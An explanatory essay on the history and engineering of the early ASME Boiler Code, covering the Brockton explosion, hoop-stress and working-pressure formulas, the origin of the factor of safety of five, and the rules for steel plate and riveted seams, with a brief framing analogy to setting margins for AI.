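# Safety factors in the early ASME Boiler Code and whether such margins could work for AI

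## Why boilers exploded and how the Code came to be written

The ASME Boiler Code, first published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in 1915, is a set of rules for building steam boilers and limiting the pressure at which each may run. Its central rule is a safety factor, a fixed margin between the pressure calculated to burst a boiler and the highest pressure its owner may use. The Code also set rules for steel, seams, testing and inspection. The committee that wrote it had no theory of how cracks destroy a steel shell, because fracture mechanics, which predicts when a crack of a given size will grow under a given stress, came decades later. People who build and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a somewhat similar position, since they have to set limits on systems whose failures they cannot yet calculate.

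### What a boiler holds

A boiler is a closed vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. The fire-tube boiler, a common factory type around 1900, was a steel cylinder, most of it full of water, with dozens of tubes running through the water from one flat end to the other. In the horizontal return tubular version the cylinder lies on its side in brickwork and the fire burns under the front. Hot gas runs back along the underside, turns, and comes forward again through the tubes on its way to the chimney. The water around the tubes boils, steam gathers in the space at the top, and a pipe takes it to an engine or to radiators. (A water-tube boiler reverses this, with the water inside the tubes and the fire outside them.)

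Most of the danger in a boiler is in the water. Water boils at 212°F at ordinary atmospheric pressure, but at about 338°F when the pressure is 100 pounds per square inch (psi) higher. A working boiler therefore holds several tons of water far above its normal boiling point, and only the pressure keeps it liquid. If the shell tears open, the pressure drops almost at once and roughly an eighth of the water flashes into steam, which takes up about 1,600 times as much room as the water it came from. One cubic foot of boiler water makes nearly 200 cubic feet of steam.

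Babcock & Wilcox's *Steam*, an 1889 catalogue from a maker of water-tube boilers, quotes an estimate by Robert Thurston, ASME's first president, that a cubic foot of hot water at 60 to 70 psi has about the energy of a pound of gunpowder. Thurston also estimated that a return tubular boiler at 75 psi stored enough energy to throw itself a little over a mile into the air. The company had an interest in promoting water-tube boilers, but Thurston did not credit these boilers with storing much less energy, pound for pound. He attributed their better record to their construction. They divide the water into small portions, so a break tends to stay local, while a violent explosion requires the whole vessel to break apart at once.

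By 1889 Babcock & Wilcox could write that boilers exploded because the shell was too weak for the pressure. People had long proposed exotic explanations, but the company said the experience of boiler insurers in America and England had left no mystery. The weakness might come from bad construction or corrosion. It could also come from uneven heating, which strains the metal each time the fire is lit, or from low water, which leaves plates bare to the fire until they soften.

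### Stress, seams and the safety factor

Steam pushes outward on every part of the shell, and the steel has to hold the cylinder together around its circumference. Engineers call the resulting pull hoop stress. To find it, imagine cutting the cylinder lengthwise into two half-pipes. For each inch of length, the steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter, and two cut edges of plate resist. So:

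hoop stress = pressure × diameter ÷ (2 × plate thickness)

In a boiler shell 72 inches across with plates three-eighths of an inch thick, every 1 psi of steam pressure puts 96 psi of hoop stress on the plate (72 ÷ 0.75). ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 30 psi as a typical steam pressure in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890, as owners demanded more work from their boilers. In that shell, the change would raise the hoop stress from 2,880 psi to 7,680 psi. The stress along the shell's length is only half the hoop stress, which is why a sound shell under too much pressure tends to split lengthwise.

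Whether the plate can bear the pull depends on its tensile strength, the stress at which a test strip of the steel breaks. Makers bent flat plates into rings and riveted the edges together, and each rivet hole weakened the seam by removing metal. If the holes remove 30 percent of the metal along a line, the seam can carry at most 70 percent of the load that solid plate could, a ratio called its joint efficiency.

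Riveters made the seam in two main ways. In a lap joint, one plate edge overlaps the other and the rivets pass through both. In a butt-and-strap joint, the edges meet and the rivets fix cover strips across them. According to *Lap Joint Explosions*, an early engineering paper on boiler failures in New South Wales, the lap joint had few advantages beyond a slightly lower cost. It was also prone to cracks that the overlapping plate hid.

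The safety factor (engineers of the period wrote "factor of safety") is the ratio of the calculated load at which a part fails to the load it is allowed to carry. If a rope breaks at 1,000 pounds and a parent hangs a swing from it that will never hold more than 200, the safety factor is 1,000 ÷ 200, or five. The parent doesn't need to work out how much a frayed strand weakens the rope, as long as the load is steady and more than a fifth of the strength is left. A boiler's load is steam pressure, so its calculated bursting pressure divided by the safety factor gives the allowable working pressure, the highest the Code allows. The calculation assumes sound plate, so an undetected crack makes the real margin smaller than the calculated one.

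### Inspection by insurers

An insurer made the first regular outside inspections of American factory boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1866, sold cover together with inspection. It had to pay for explosions that its inspectors failed to prevent, so it had an interest in finding defects.

Babcock & Wilcox's catalogue reported that by the start of 1888 Hartford had inspected 799,582 boilers and found 522,873 defects, 93,022 of them dangerous. These figures don't support the catalogue's conclusion that more than one boiler in nine in common use was in a dangerous condition. ASME puts the number of boilers in service nationwide in 1890 at some 100,000, so Hartford must have counted the same boilers many times, and one bad boiler can have several dangerous defects. The figures for seams are more useful. Inspectors had found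 24,944 fractures at or near the seams or through the lines of rivets, and 11,259 of these, or 45 percent, were already dangerous when discovered.

### Brockton, 20 March 1905

R. B. Grover & Company made the Emerson shoe in a steam-heated, four-storey wooden factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The factory normally used a newer, larger boiler and kept an older one in reserve. The chief engineer, David Rockwell, did not trust the old boiler, according to a centenary article in the 2005 bulletin of the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. On Sunday 19 March 1905, the staff took the large boiler out of service and fired up the old one. It exploded the next morning, at 7:50 according to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018).

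Hartford had insured and inspected the boiler since 1891, when it was new, and published a detailed technical account of the explosion in its magazine, The Locomotive (*The Brockton Boiler Explosion*, 1905). It was a return tubular boiler with the dimensions of the worked example above: 72 inches across and 17 feet long, with 140 tubes and a shell of four rings, each a single plate closed by a lap joint. In 1891 an inspector gave it a hydrostatic test, filling it with water and raising the pressure above working pressure to see whether it would hold, and it held at 150 psi. Fourteen years later the lengthwise seam of the rear ring gave way, and the three front rings, with the tubes still in them, flew 211 feet.

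The building and its contents made the disaster much worse. One wing of the factory collapsed immediately, breaking the sprinkler pipes, and fire broke out within minutes. About 400 people were at work, half of them in the part that fell, and many survived the fall but burned in the wreckage. An engineering study for the inquest also blamed naphtha, a flammable solvent that the company stored behind the boiler house, and estimated that without it about a quarter as many people would have died.

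Accounts agree that 58 people died but disagree on the number injured. The Locomotive, ASME and *Lap Joint Explosions* all give 117, while the National Board article gives 150. The lower figure is the better one to use because it dates from the weeks after the explosion. However, The Locomotive counted only people in the collapsed part of the building, and some workers elsewhere hurt themselves jumping from windows, so the higher figure may be a wider count. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* and the society's other histories mistakenly date the explosion to 10 March, which was a Friday in 1905. The Locomotive, printed the following month, gives Monday 20 March, and the city held its centenary memorial on the 20th.

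Boiler explosions were usually blamed on low water or a careless engineer. Massachusetts law already required every boiler to have a fusible plug, made of soft metal that melts and lets the steam out if the water drops too far. Investigators found the Brockton plug unmelted. C. E. Roberts, a manager at Hartford, said within a day or so that there seemed to have been no carelessness and that the cause was "a defect that was impossible to discover." The Locomotive identified the defect as a crack at the lap joint, deep in the plate but not yet through it, so it did not leak and could not be seen from inside or outside. An inspector had examined the boiler on 28 December 1904, found nothing wrong, and passed it for further service.

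Hartford had a reason to call the crack undiscoverable, since the alternative was that its inspector had missed it. Three of the five boiler experts at the inquest also worked for insurance companies, but the other two were state inspectors, and they agreed. The claim had also been made before. After an explosion at Rochester in 1897, American Machinist quoted the opinion that no inspection "save cutting the boiler to pieces" could have found the crack in that boiler's joint. It is harder to tell whether the old boiler was carrying too much pressure. Rockwell died in the explosion, and his widow said he had been irritable for days at having to run it at a pressure too high for it. A company official answered that Rockwell took his orders on pressure from Hartford. But an assistant who had left the boiler house five minutes before the explosion said that the gauge was in the safe range. If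 the gauge was right, the crack had used up the safety margin at ordinary working pressure.

District Attorney Asa French found nobody criminally responsible, but he said the moral responsibility lay with whoever had devised the lap-joint boiler. His remark moved the blame from the people who ran and inspected boilers to the people who designed them. Regulating design would require a different kind of law from one about plugs.

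### The Massachusetts rules

That law took two years to pass and followed a second accident. In December 1906 a boiler exploded at another shoe factory, in Lynn, and killed one person. A month later the new governor called for prompt action in his inaugural address, and in 1907 the legislature passed an act on the operation and inspection of steam boilers. The Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Relative To The Operation And Inspection Of Steam Boilers* (1908) followed.

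A five-man Board of Boiler Rules drew up the technical requirements and published them in 1908. *The True Harnessing of Steam* credits ASME with assembling the board, but ASME's other account says the state established it, and the National Board also describes it as the product of legislative work. The board is still a state body. The current statute, the Massachusetts General Court's *Board of boiler rules*, makes a state inspector the chair and reserves seats for an operating engineer and for representatives of boiler users, makers and insurers.

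The first set of rules ran to about three pages. It capped pressure (at 25 psi for cast-iron boilers, for instance) and set requirements for plugs and rivets. It was the first real boiler code in any American state, and manufacturers complained of needless government interference.

### One code in place of many

Three years later, in 1911, the boiler manufacturer Edward Meier proposed a national code. He was president of both ASME and the Heine Boiler Company, and an active member of the American Boiler Manufacturers Association. ASME formed a committee that year, and according to ASME the work involved makers, users and government agencies. John Stevens, a consulting engineer who had sat on the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee.

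Makers had only recently objected to the Massachusetts rules, and they probably came to want a single code because their alternatives had changed. Before 1907 they could hope for no rules. Once one state had rules and others might follow, they could face up to 48 different sets. A boiler is heavy and expensive, and a shop in one state may build it for a customer in another. If two states differ on plate thickness or seam type, the shop needs two designs and perhaps two stocks of steel, and it can't sell a finished boiler in the other state when an order falls through. The same shell might also be rated for 100 psi in one state and 90 in the next, which is awkward to explain to a buyer. A single code removes these problems. It also stops a competitor from winning orders with thinner plate, though how much this mattered to Meier and his colleagues is a guess. This explanation fits the National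 Board's history, which treats the Massachusetts board as the impetus for a national code with uniform manufacturing standards from state to state.

Many people in the trade still opposed the Code. Some makers opposed any limit on steam pressure. Several railroad managers wanted their inspection requirements kept separate from those for stationary boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest against "the propaganda for state control of boiler design," and accused the society of underhanded dealing and of trying to sabotage his company. We know of these objections mostly through ASME, which won the argument. The historian Eugene Ferguson, in *Risk and the American Engineering Profession* (1987), knew of only one study of codes and standards that was critical rather than promotional or ceremonial, so the opponents quite possibly had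 a better case than the society's histories suggest.

ASME's *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914) was a preprint from the society's *Transactions*. The Code came out in 1915 as the 1914 edition and filled 114 small pages. ASME had no power to make anyone follow it, so each state had to write the Code into its own law to make it binding.

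## The pressure formula and its factor of five

California was one of the states that wrote the Code into their own rules. In 1916 its Industrial Accident Commission printed the whole text in *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* for employers and workers to comment on. The state's changes all concern boilers already in use, so the pressure rule for new boilers in this reprint is ASME's own.

### From hoop stress to the rule

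Cut the shell into two half-pipes again, this time with an inside radius R. Steam at pressure P pushes each inch of them apart with a force of P × 2R, because the parts of its push parallel to the cut cancel out. Two edges of plate, with thickness t and stress s, have to balance that force:

2 × s × t = P × 2R, so s = P × R ÷ t

This is the earlier hoop stress formula with the radius in place of the diameter. If TS is the tensile strength of the steel and E the joint efficiency, the seam gives way when the hoop stress in the plate reaches TS × E. Putting that in place of s and solving for the pressure gives:

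bursting pressure = (TS × t × E) ÷ R

The Code divides this by the safety factor, FS, to get the allowable working pressure:

P = (TS × t × E) ÷ (R × FS)

The Iowa Legislature (2025) still prints the same formula in its rule for boilers installed before July 1983. The Code defines the terms as follows:

- P is the maximum allowable working pressure in psi, measured above the pressure of the atmosphere.
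- TS is the tensile strength that the steelmaker stamped on the plate, in psi. The stamp gives the bottom of the range for that grade, which is 55,000 psi for ordinary boiler plate.
- t is the minimum plate thickness in the weakest course, in inches. (A course is one of the rings that make up the shell.)
- E is the efficiency of the lengthwise seam, or of the metal between a row of tube holes if that is weaker.
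- R is the inside radius of the weakest course, in inches.
- FS is the factor of safety, and for new boilers it is 5.

Most of these definitions are conservative even before the factor of five is applied. For example, ordinary plate could test anywhere from 55,000 to 65,000 psi, but the formula did not allow a higher pressure for steel at the top of that range.

### One boiler worked through

Suppose a new boiler has an inside radius of 36 inches, half-inch plate of 55,000 psi steel, and a seam efficiency of 0.80.

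bursting pressure = (55,000 × 0.5 × 0.80) ÷ 36 = 611 psi

allowable working pressure = 611 ÷ 5 = 122 psi

At 122 psi the hoop stress in the solid plate is 8,800 psi. The seam has only four-fifths of the plate's strength, so the stress on the metal left in it is 8,800 ÷ 0.80, or 11,000 psi, which is one-fifth of 55,000 psi, as the factor of five requires. If the shell is 17 feet long, like the one at Brockton, steam at this pressure pushes its two halves apart with a force of about 1.8 million pounds.

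The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the boiler | Allowable pressure (psi) |
|---|---|
| None | 122 |
| Tensile strength 50,000 psi instead of 55,000 | 111 |
| Plate 7/16 inch thick instead of 1/2 | 107 |
| Joint efficiency 0.70 instead of 0.80 | 107 |
| Radius 30 inches instead of 36 | 147 |
| Safety factor 4 instead of 5 | 153 |
| Safety factor 6 instead of 5 | 102 |

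Pressure is proportional to strength, thickness and joint efficiency, and inversely proportional to radius and safety factor. For the boiler in the table, adding a sixteenth of an inch of plate raises the pressure as much as adding ten points of joint efficiency, so a maker could get more pressure by using thicker plate or by riveting better. With a factor of four, this boiler could run at 122 psi with plate 0.4 inches thick. A factor of five takes a quarter more steel in the shell for the same pressure.

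The formula works only for cylinders. Many farm engines had locomotive-type boilers, in which water also surrounds a flat-sided firebox. The cylinder equation can't give the right working pressure for such a boiler, according to an article in Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery. Separate paragraphs of the Code cover flat plates and the stays that brace them.

### Where five came from

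The pressure rule sets the factor at five without giving a reason. The committee came closest to explaining it in the letter it sent to ASME's council with the finished rules in February 1915. It wrote that its primary object was safe boilers, and that it had tried not to cause "undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice." The letter contains no calculation. An advisory committee that included boiler makers, boiler users and an insurance engineer approved the rules unanimously, which suggests that the trade already found a factor of five acceptable.

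Safety factors for boilers had a long history and varied widely. *The steam engine*, an early treatise, had a section on the "excess of strength" that makes a boiler safe. It pointed out that the force crushing an empty boiler is limited to atmospheric pressure, whereas the force tending to burst one depends on how heavily someone has loaded the safety valve. In 1817 a British parliamentary committee, meeting after a fatal explosion in London, recommended setting safety valves at one-third of the test pressure. Later in the century the engineer William Fairbairn argued at one time for a factor of seven. William Rankine, another leading British engineer, wanted eight because steam is a live load, one that comes and goes. But the Manchester Steam Users' Association, which Fairbairn had founded to prevent explosions, thought four was enough if the boiler was well built and regularly inspected.

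I think much of the gap between four and eight came from differences in information rather than disagreement about steel. Some engineers called the factor of safety a measure of their ignorance, and an association that inspected its members' boilers had less uncertainty to allow for than a professor writing a rule for all boilers.

American textbooks also varied in the factors they used. Stanley Institute's *Practical Railroading* (1913) works an example with a factor of eight and a working stress of 9,000 psi, which implies steel with a tensile strength of 72,000 psi. But the same book gives the strength of mild steel boiler plate as 55,000 to 65,000 psi, so the actual factor in the example is about six to seven. William Kent's engineering handbook, according to another article in Farm Collector, recommended at least six for parts that alternate between tension and compression. For the crankshaft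 of a reversing traction engine, where the stresses are hard to predict, the right factor might be as high as forty.

The Code's factor of five most likely came directly from Massachusetts. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history of California's boiler regulation by Cook, one of the state's engineers, lists the factors in force in ten places in 1921. Massachusetts was still using its own rules for new boilers then, with a factor of five. Its entry dates from 1919, after the Code, but Detroit's scale for older boilers has the same figures as the Massachusetts one, and Cook dates it to 1910. The Massachusetts numbers were therefore probably in circulation before ASME's committee first met. Stevens, the committee's chairman, had also come from the Massachusetts board.

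Britain set margins differently, by splitting part of the margin into separate penalties. Parsons's *Steam-Boilers* (1907) reprinted the constants that the Board of Trade, a government department, used for furnace flues, the large tubes that contain the fire and have to resist pressure from outside. The allowed pressure was proportional to a constant that depended on how the shop had made the flue. The constant was 90,000 for a welded seam and 60,000 for a single-riveted lap joint with punched holes and unbevelled edges. The worse flue was therefore allowed a third less pressure, as if its safety factor had gone up by half.

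The Hongkong Government Gazette (1909) printed draft rules of the same kind for boiler shells. They gave lap joints a lower constant and subtracted a sixteenth of an inch from the plate's thickness before calculating its strength, presumably to allow for corrosion. This reduces the calculated strength of a half-inch plate by an eighth and that of a quarter-inch plate by a quarter. British Columbia used a basic factor of four and increased it for poor condition and bad construction.

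The Code's formula accounts for the seam's calculated strength through E, and the factor of five covers nearly everything else. A bad workshop gets the same factor as a good one, as long as both meet the Code's separate requirements for steel and seams. This loses some information, but an inspector can check the result with a ruler, the stamp on the plate and a drawing of the seam. The British penalties were more finely graded, but I doubt they were much more scientific, because their constants move in steps of 5,000, which suggests that someone chose them by judgement.

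### What the five had to absorb

The calculated bursting pressure of the boiler above is 611 psi, but nobody would have known its real bursting pressure without bursting it. The two could differ for many reasons.

The steelmaker tested strips from each plate, but the rest of the plate could be worse. Gas bubbles collect at the top of a steel ingot as it cools, and *Practical Railroading* warns that if the mill doesn't cut off enough of that end, rolling spreads them into layers inside the plate. The test could also overstate the steel's strength, because a strip pulled quickly tends to give a higher figure than one pulled slowly, and a strip with a narrow neck appears stronger than a straight one.

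The calculation uses the plate's original thickness, so wear lowers the actual safety factor even if the pressure stays the same. If corrosion removes a sixteenth of an inch from half-inch plate, the factor drops from 5 to about 4.4, and losing an eighth of an inch lowers it to 3.75.

The formula also assumes an evenly spread load, which a real seam doesn't have. The two plates of a lap joint pull slightly out of line, so the joint bends as the pressure tends to straighten it. *Practical Railroading* describes this bending, and *Stresses in Lap Joints* reports measurements of it on a boiler. In one series, the experimenters used mirrors to detect the plate's bending but couldn't measure the direct pull at the same spot. The bending figures alone were high enough to indicate excessive stresses. E doesn't account for this bending because it compares the strength of the seam with that of the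 plate as if both were pulled straight.

Engineers knew that intermittent stress is harder on metal than steady stress. People also made mistakes, such as misreading a gauge or getting the arithmetic wrong. Boilers could also have hidden flaws. The proprietor of an Illinois machine works, with more than sixty years in the business, complained in Farm Collector that every boiler formula, including the Code's, assumes perfect sheets and seams. He put more trust in tapping the plates with a hammer, which he said inspectors no longer did.

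These effects multiply. Suppose corrosion has taken an eighth of an inch from the half-inch plate, and bending doubles the stress at the worst point of the seam (the doubling is an invented figure). The factor at that point is then 5 × 0.75 ÷ 2, or about 1.9. Even if it fell to one, the shell wouldn't necessarily burst, because soft steel can stretch a little at an overloaded spot and pass some of the load to the surrounding metal. But most of the margin has gone, and the pressure gauge wouldn't show the corrosion or the bending.

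The committee never calculated how much of the five each problem needed, and it could not have done so with any confidence given what was known at the time. It relied on experience, which showed that boilers built with factors around five mostly held. This evidence was real but one-sided, because an explosion shows that one boiler's margin was too small, but thirty years of safe operation doesn't show whether a factor of four would have been enough. Later committees reduced the factor as they learned more.

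### The margin against permanent stretching

The factor of five is a margin against breaking, but steel suffers permanent damage well before it breaks. Under a light load, a steel plate stretches slightly and springs back when the load is removed. Past a stress called the yield point, it stays stretched. In a boiler, this can loosen rivets and open seams even if nothing bursts.

The Code required boiler plate to have a yield point of at least half its tensile strength. For 55,000 psi steel this means 27,500 psi. The stress at the seam of the worked boiler is 11,000 psi, so:

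margin against yielding = 27,500 ÷ 11,000 = 2.5

Typical steel somewhat exceeded the minimum. *Practical Railroading* gives mild steel plate an elastic limit, a closely related measure, of 30,000 to 33,000 psi, which would make the margin between 2.7 and 3. According to the book, the elastic limit of the same material can vary a good deal with how the mill heated, cooled and worked it. It can fall as low as 40 percent of the tensile strength, which would be 22,000 psi and give a margin of two. The Code's minimum ruled out such plate if the test strip was typical of the plate.

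The margin was even smaller during a hydrostatic test. *Practical Railroading* gives the usual test pressure as one and a half times the working pressure, and says designers should ensure that the test doesn't permanently deform any part. For the boiler in the worked example, the test would raise the stress at the seam to 16,500 psi and cut the margin against yielding to about 1.7. An inspector could therefore raise the test pressure only so far without damaging the boiler.

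I don't think this makes the five misleading, since the Code defined it against tensile strength from the start. But a boiler with a safety factor of five could not run at four times its allowed pressure without damage, as someone hearing the term might assume. The average stress on the metal in the seam would be 44,000 psi, far above the yield point.

### Boilers already in use

A maker could reach a factor of five in a new boiler by using more steel. The owner of an old boiler could only reach it by lowering the pressure, and an engine that needs 90 psi does less work at 75. The rules for existing boilers therefore started from lower factors than the rule for new ones, although old boilers were more dangerous.

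The California draft required an existing boiler with butt-and-strap seams to have a safety factor of at least 4 one year after the orders took effect, and at least 4.5 after five years. If the boiler in the worked example had been an old one, it could have run at 153 psi at first and 136 psi later, compared with 122 psi if built new. The New York State Industrial Commission's *Rules for the construction, installation, inspection and maintenance of steam boilers* (1917) put its paragraphs on existing boilers into effect in July 1917 and those on new construction six months later.

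The main worry was hidden cracks in lap seams, and many jurisdictions raised the factor for lap-seam boilers as they aged. The table gives some of the figures Cook collected for 1921.

| Jurisdiction | Lap seam, up to 10 years | 10 to 15 years | 15 to 20 years | Over 20 years | Butt-and-strap seam | Second-hand, lap seam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
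| New York, New Jersey | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Missouri, Wisconsin | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Massachusetts, Detroit | 5 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 6 | 4.5 | 8 |

Suppose a lap-seam boiler is the same size as the one at Brockton, with three-eighths-inch plate and a radius of 36 inches. If the seam is 70 percent efficient and the steel's tensile strength is 55,000 psi (the value the Code prescribes when the actual strength is unknown), the calculated bursting pressure is 401 psi. In California the owner could run it at up to 89 psi for its first ten years and 73 psi once it was over twenty years old. In Massachusetts the limit would start at 80 psi and fall to 67 psi.

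The rules were stricter if the boiler was sold. The Code called a boiler second-hand if both its owner and its location changed, and required a factor of 5.5, or five if the maker had built it to the new rules. Massachusetts required a factor of eight for second-hand lap-seam boilers, which limited the buyer to 50 psi. This must have removed much of the resale value, and it gave owners a reason to scrap old lap-seam boilers instead of selling them to smaller businesses. The second-hand factors didn't apply when a factory was sold with its boiler in place.

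Age is a crude measure of a boiler's condition, and in 1925 California refined it by defining age as the time a boiler had spent under steam. A boiler kept in reserve therefore aged more slowly than one that ran every day. The state's 1916 draft also set higher factors for boilers with missing records, at least 5.5 for a lap-seam boiler whose age nobody could establish and at least 6 for a boiler brought in later without ASME's stamp. With a factor of six, the boiler in the worked example would drop from 122 psi to 102 psi because it lacked a stamp, even if its steel and seams were the same as a stamped boiler's.

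Buyers of new boilers may have done better. Western manufacturers had feared that the Code would let eastern firms take over their market, but Cook reports that California's leading maker built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and built them 30 percent cheaper. This is weak evidence about the Code, because it covers only one company in years when the First World War raised demand for all kinds of machinery, but it suggests that a factor of five didn't make new boilers unaffordable.

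Some of the penalties on old boilers are still in force. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Maximum Allowable Working Pressure of Existing Installations* accepts a factor of five for a non-Code boiler that was inspected and reported to the state before 1936. Without that report, a lap-seam boiler needs a factor of eight. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 41* also requires eight for boilers with long lap seams, and if the owner moves one, it may carry only 15 psi, which the Code treats as a pressure for heating buildings. *UFC 3-430-07* (2003), a US military manual, sets a general minimum of 4.5 for existing boilers and has the inspector raise it if the boiler's condition requires. South Dakota has replaced the sliding scale with an age limit. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Age limit of boilers in excess of 30 inches*, a lap-riveted boiler may run above 50 psi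 only until it is 20 years old.

Once someone found a crack in a lengthwise seam, the Code set the boiler's allowable pressure at zero. It did not provide a larger safety factor that would let the boiler keep running at reduced pressure.

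## Rules for steel and seams

The pressure formula gives a boiler a real safety factor of five only if the plate is as strong as the figure stamped on it and the seam is as strong as calculated. If a mill stamps 55,000 psi on a plate that breaks at 44,000, the formula still gives the same pressure, but the real factor is four. If careless work on the rivet holes has also ruined a tenth of the metal between them, the factor falls to 3.6. The committee therefore wrote detailed rules on how mills made and tested plate and how boiler shops joined it.

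### What the steel had to do

The Code allowed two grades of boiler plate, flange and firebox. Firebox steel had the tighter limits, and makers had to use it for any plate under pressure that the fire or its hot gases touched. The text that the California Industrial Accident Commission reprinted sets these requirements:

| Property | Flange | Firebox |
|---|---|---|
| Tensile strength (psi) | 55,000 to 65,000 | 55,000 to 63,000 |
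| Phosphorus, maximum, acid-lined furnace | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Phosphorus, maximum, basic-lined furnace | 0.04% | 0.035% |
| Sulphur, maximum | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Stretch before breaking, minimum percent | 1,500,000 ÷ tensile strength | 1,500,000 ÷ tensile strength |
| Largest internal seam or cavity | no limit | 1/4 inch |

The chemical limits excluded steel that was brittle because of its composition, which no one could see on the surface. Phosphorus makes steel crack easily when cold, and sulphur makes it crack easily when hot. The Stanley Institute manual calls these defects "cold short" and "hot short". Carbon strengthens steel but makes it less able to stretch, so the Code capped it at 0.25 percent, or 0.30 percent in thicker plates.

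The mill also had to cut test strips from every plate it rolled. A machine pulled one strip until it broke, which gave the tensile strength, the yield point and the elongation (how much an 8-inch length of the strip had stretched). Under the rule in the table, steel that broke at 60,000 psi had to stretch by at least 25 percent, or two inches, and steel that broke at 55,000 psi by at least about 27 percent.

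For the cold-bend test, the mill folded a second strip flat on itself, and the strip failed if the outside of the fold cracked. Plates over an inch thick only had to bend around a pin. A third strip had to pass the same test after the mill heated it to cherry red and plunged it into water. This caught steel that hardens when it cools quickly. A furnace plate might cool this way if it overheated and cold water then reached it.

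Firebox steel was also tested for the gas bubbles and layers that a bad ingot leaves inside a plate. The tester cut three shallow grooves across a piece of the broken tension strip, snapped it at each groove with light hammer blows, and looked for cavities on the broken faces, with a pocket lens if necessary.

### Why strong plate could fail the test

A flange plate that tested at 70,000 psi failed the specification, even though it was stronger than the formula required. Hartford's magazine had explained why in the 1890s, in a passage that American Machinist reprinted: steel of high tensile strength is almost certain to lack ductility, the ability to stretch without breaking.

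Ductile plate can stretch slightly at an overloaded spot, such as the metal beside a rivet hole, but hard plate can't and is likely to "let go, or at least start a crack," according to the manual from the Stanley Institute.

Without an upper limit on tensile strength, the pressure formula would have given makers a reason to choose hard steel. A plate stamped 80,000 psi would have been allowed 45 percent more pressure than one of the same thickness stamped 55,000 psi, with the same nominal safety factor of five. The limit prevented this, and the stretching and bending tests checked ductility directly.

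Much of this was already insurers' practice. By 1897 Hartford's specification capped the tensile strength of plate exposed to the fire at 65,000 psi and required 25 percent elongation, a yield point of about half the tensile strength, and bend tests hot, cold and after quenching. The Code left out another of Hartford's ductility requirements, that the test strip narrow by at least 56 percent at the break.

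### Who tested the plate, and how an inspector could trace it

The steelmaker did the testing at its own works. It also had to analyse a sample from each melt and send the results to the purchaser, who could repeat the analysis on a broken test strip. The purchaser's inspector could enter the works at any time while the order was in progress, but a boiler maker that trusted its supplier could skip the visit. If a test strip "develops flaws", the steelmaker could discard it and cut another. That was reasonable if the flaw came from machining the strip, but a lenient tester could use the rule to pass a bad plate.

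The steelmakers helped set the limits. Their trade association and several groups of boiler makers approved the specification in October 1914, after a conference with the committee and further changes. The limits therefore probably reflect what ordinary mills could produce as well as what a boiler needed.

Once a plate passed, the mill stamped it with the mill's name, the grade, the melt or slab number, and the bottom of the strength range. Each shell plate had this stamp in three places, normally near two opposite corners and in the middle, and the boiler shop had to lay out its work so that at least one stamp stayed visible. An inspector could then read the strength to use in the formula from the finished boiler. If he doubted the plate, he could use the melt number to find its test results, because the test strips carried the same number.

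The boiler had its own stamp too, with ASME's symbol, the builder's name and a serial number, and it could not be covered with insulation. An inspector could also rely on the thickness in the formula, since a plate could be at most a hundredth of an inch thinner than ordered, which is 2 percent of a half-inch plate.

### Calculating the strength of a seam

The simplest seam has one row of rivets. Its pitch, p, is the distance from the centre of one rivet to the centre of the next, and each hole has a diameter d. In every length p of the seam, the hole removes d and leaves p − d. If the seam fails by tearing between the holes, its efficiency is therefore:

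E = (p − d) ÷ p

The Code works through a single-riveted lap joint in quarter-inch plate, with a pitch of 1⅝ inches and holes of 11/16 inch. The plate between the holes has (1.625 − 0.6875) ÷ 1.625, or about 58 percent, of the strength of solid plate. A seam can also fail if the plates slide past each other and shear the rivet, or if the rivet crushes the plate it presses against. The Code assumed that steel rivets shear at 44,000 psi and that plate crushes at 95,000 psi, and it took the lowest result as the strength of the seam.

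| Way of failing, for one pitch of the seam | Load (pounds) | Share of solid plate |
|---|---|---|
| Plate tears between the holes | 12,890 | 58% |
| Rivet shears | 16,332 | 73% |
| Plate crushes in front of the rivet | 16,328 | 73% |
| Solid plate, for comparison | 22,343 | 100% |

A rivet can also tear out through the edge of the plate. The Code therefore required the centre of each hole to be at least one and a half hole diameters from the edge.

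The maker of this seam could space the rivets further apart to leave more plate between the holes, but then each rivet would hold a longer piece of seam. At a pitch of 1⅞ inches, tearing and crushing become equally likely and the efficiency peaks at about 63 percent. To do much better with the same plate and rivets, the maker needs more rows.

The Code's example of a lap joint with two rows of rivets has an efficiency of 74 percent. Its example of a butt-and-strap joint with two rows on each side has an efficiency of 82 percent, and New York State's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* still contain the same example with the same figures. Most of the rivets in the butt-and-strap joint pass through a strap, the plate and a second strap, so they would have to shear in two places at once. The Code counts them as twice as strong, and the maker can space the outer row widely, at 4⅞ inches.

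A better seam allowed more pressure. The butt-and-strap example uses three-eighths-inch plate, the thickness assumed earlier for a boiler of Brockton's size. With a safety factor of five, that boiler could run at 80 psi with a 70 percent seam and at 94 psi with the 82 percent seam.

### Rivet holes

The efficiency calculation treats all the metal between the holes as sound, but making the holes could damage it. Punching was quick, but forcing a tool through cold plate hardened the metal around the hole and could leave small cracks in it. Drilling did much less damage. According to Chest of Books' *Riveted Joints In Boiler Shells Continued*, the main objection to drilling was that it took longer and cost more. The holes were hard to line up if a shop drilled the plates separately. If it drilled them together, it had to take them apart again to remove the rough burr the drill left between them.

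The Code required shops to use the more expensive method of making rivet holes, which was to bolt the plates and straps together in position, drill through all of them, then separate them and clear off the burrs. A shop could save some drilling by punching smaller holes first and then drilling or reaming them to full size, which cut away the metal that the punch had damaged. Drilling the plates together also made the holes line up, so nobody had to force the plates into place to get a rivet through.

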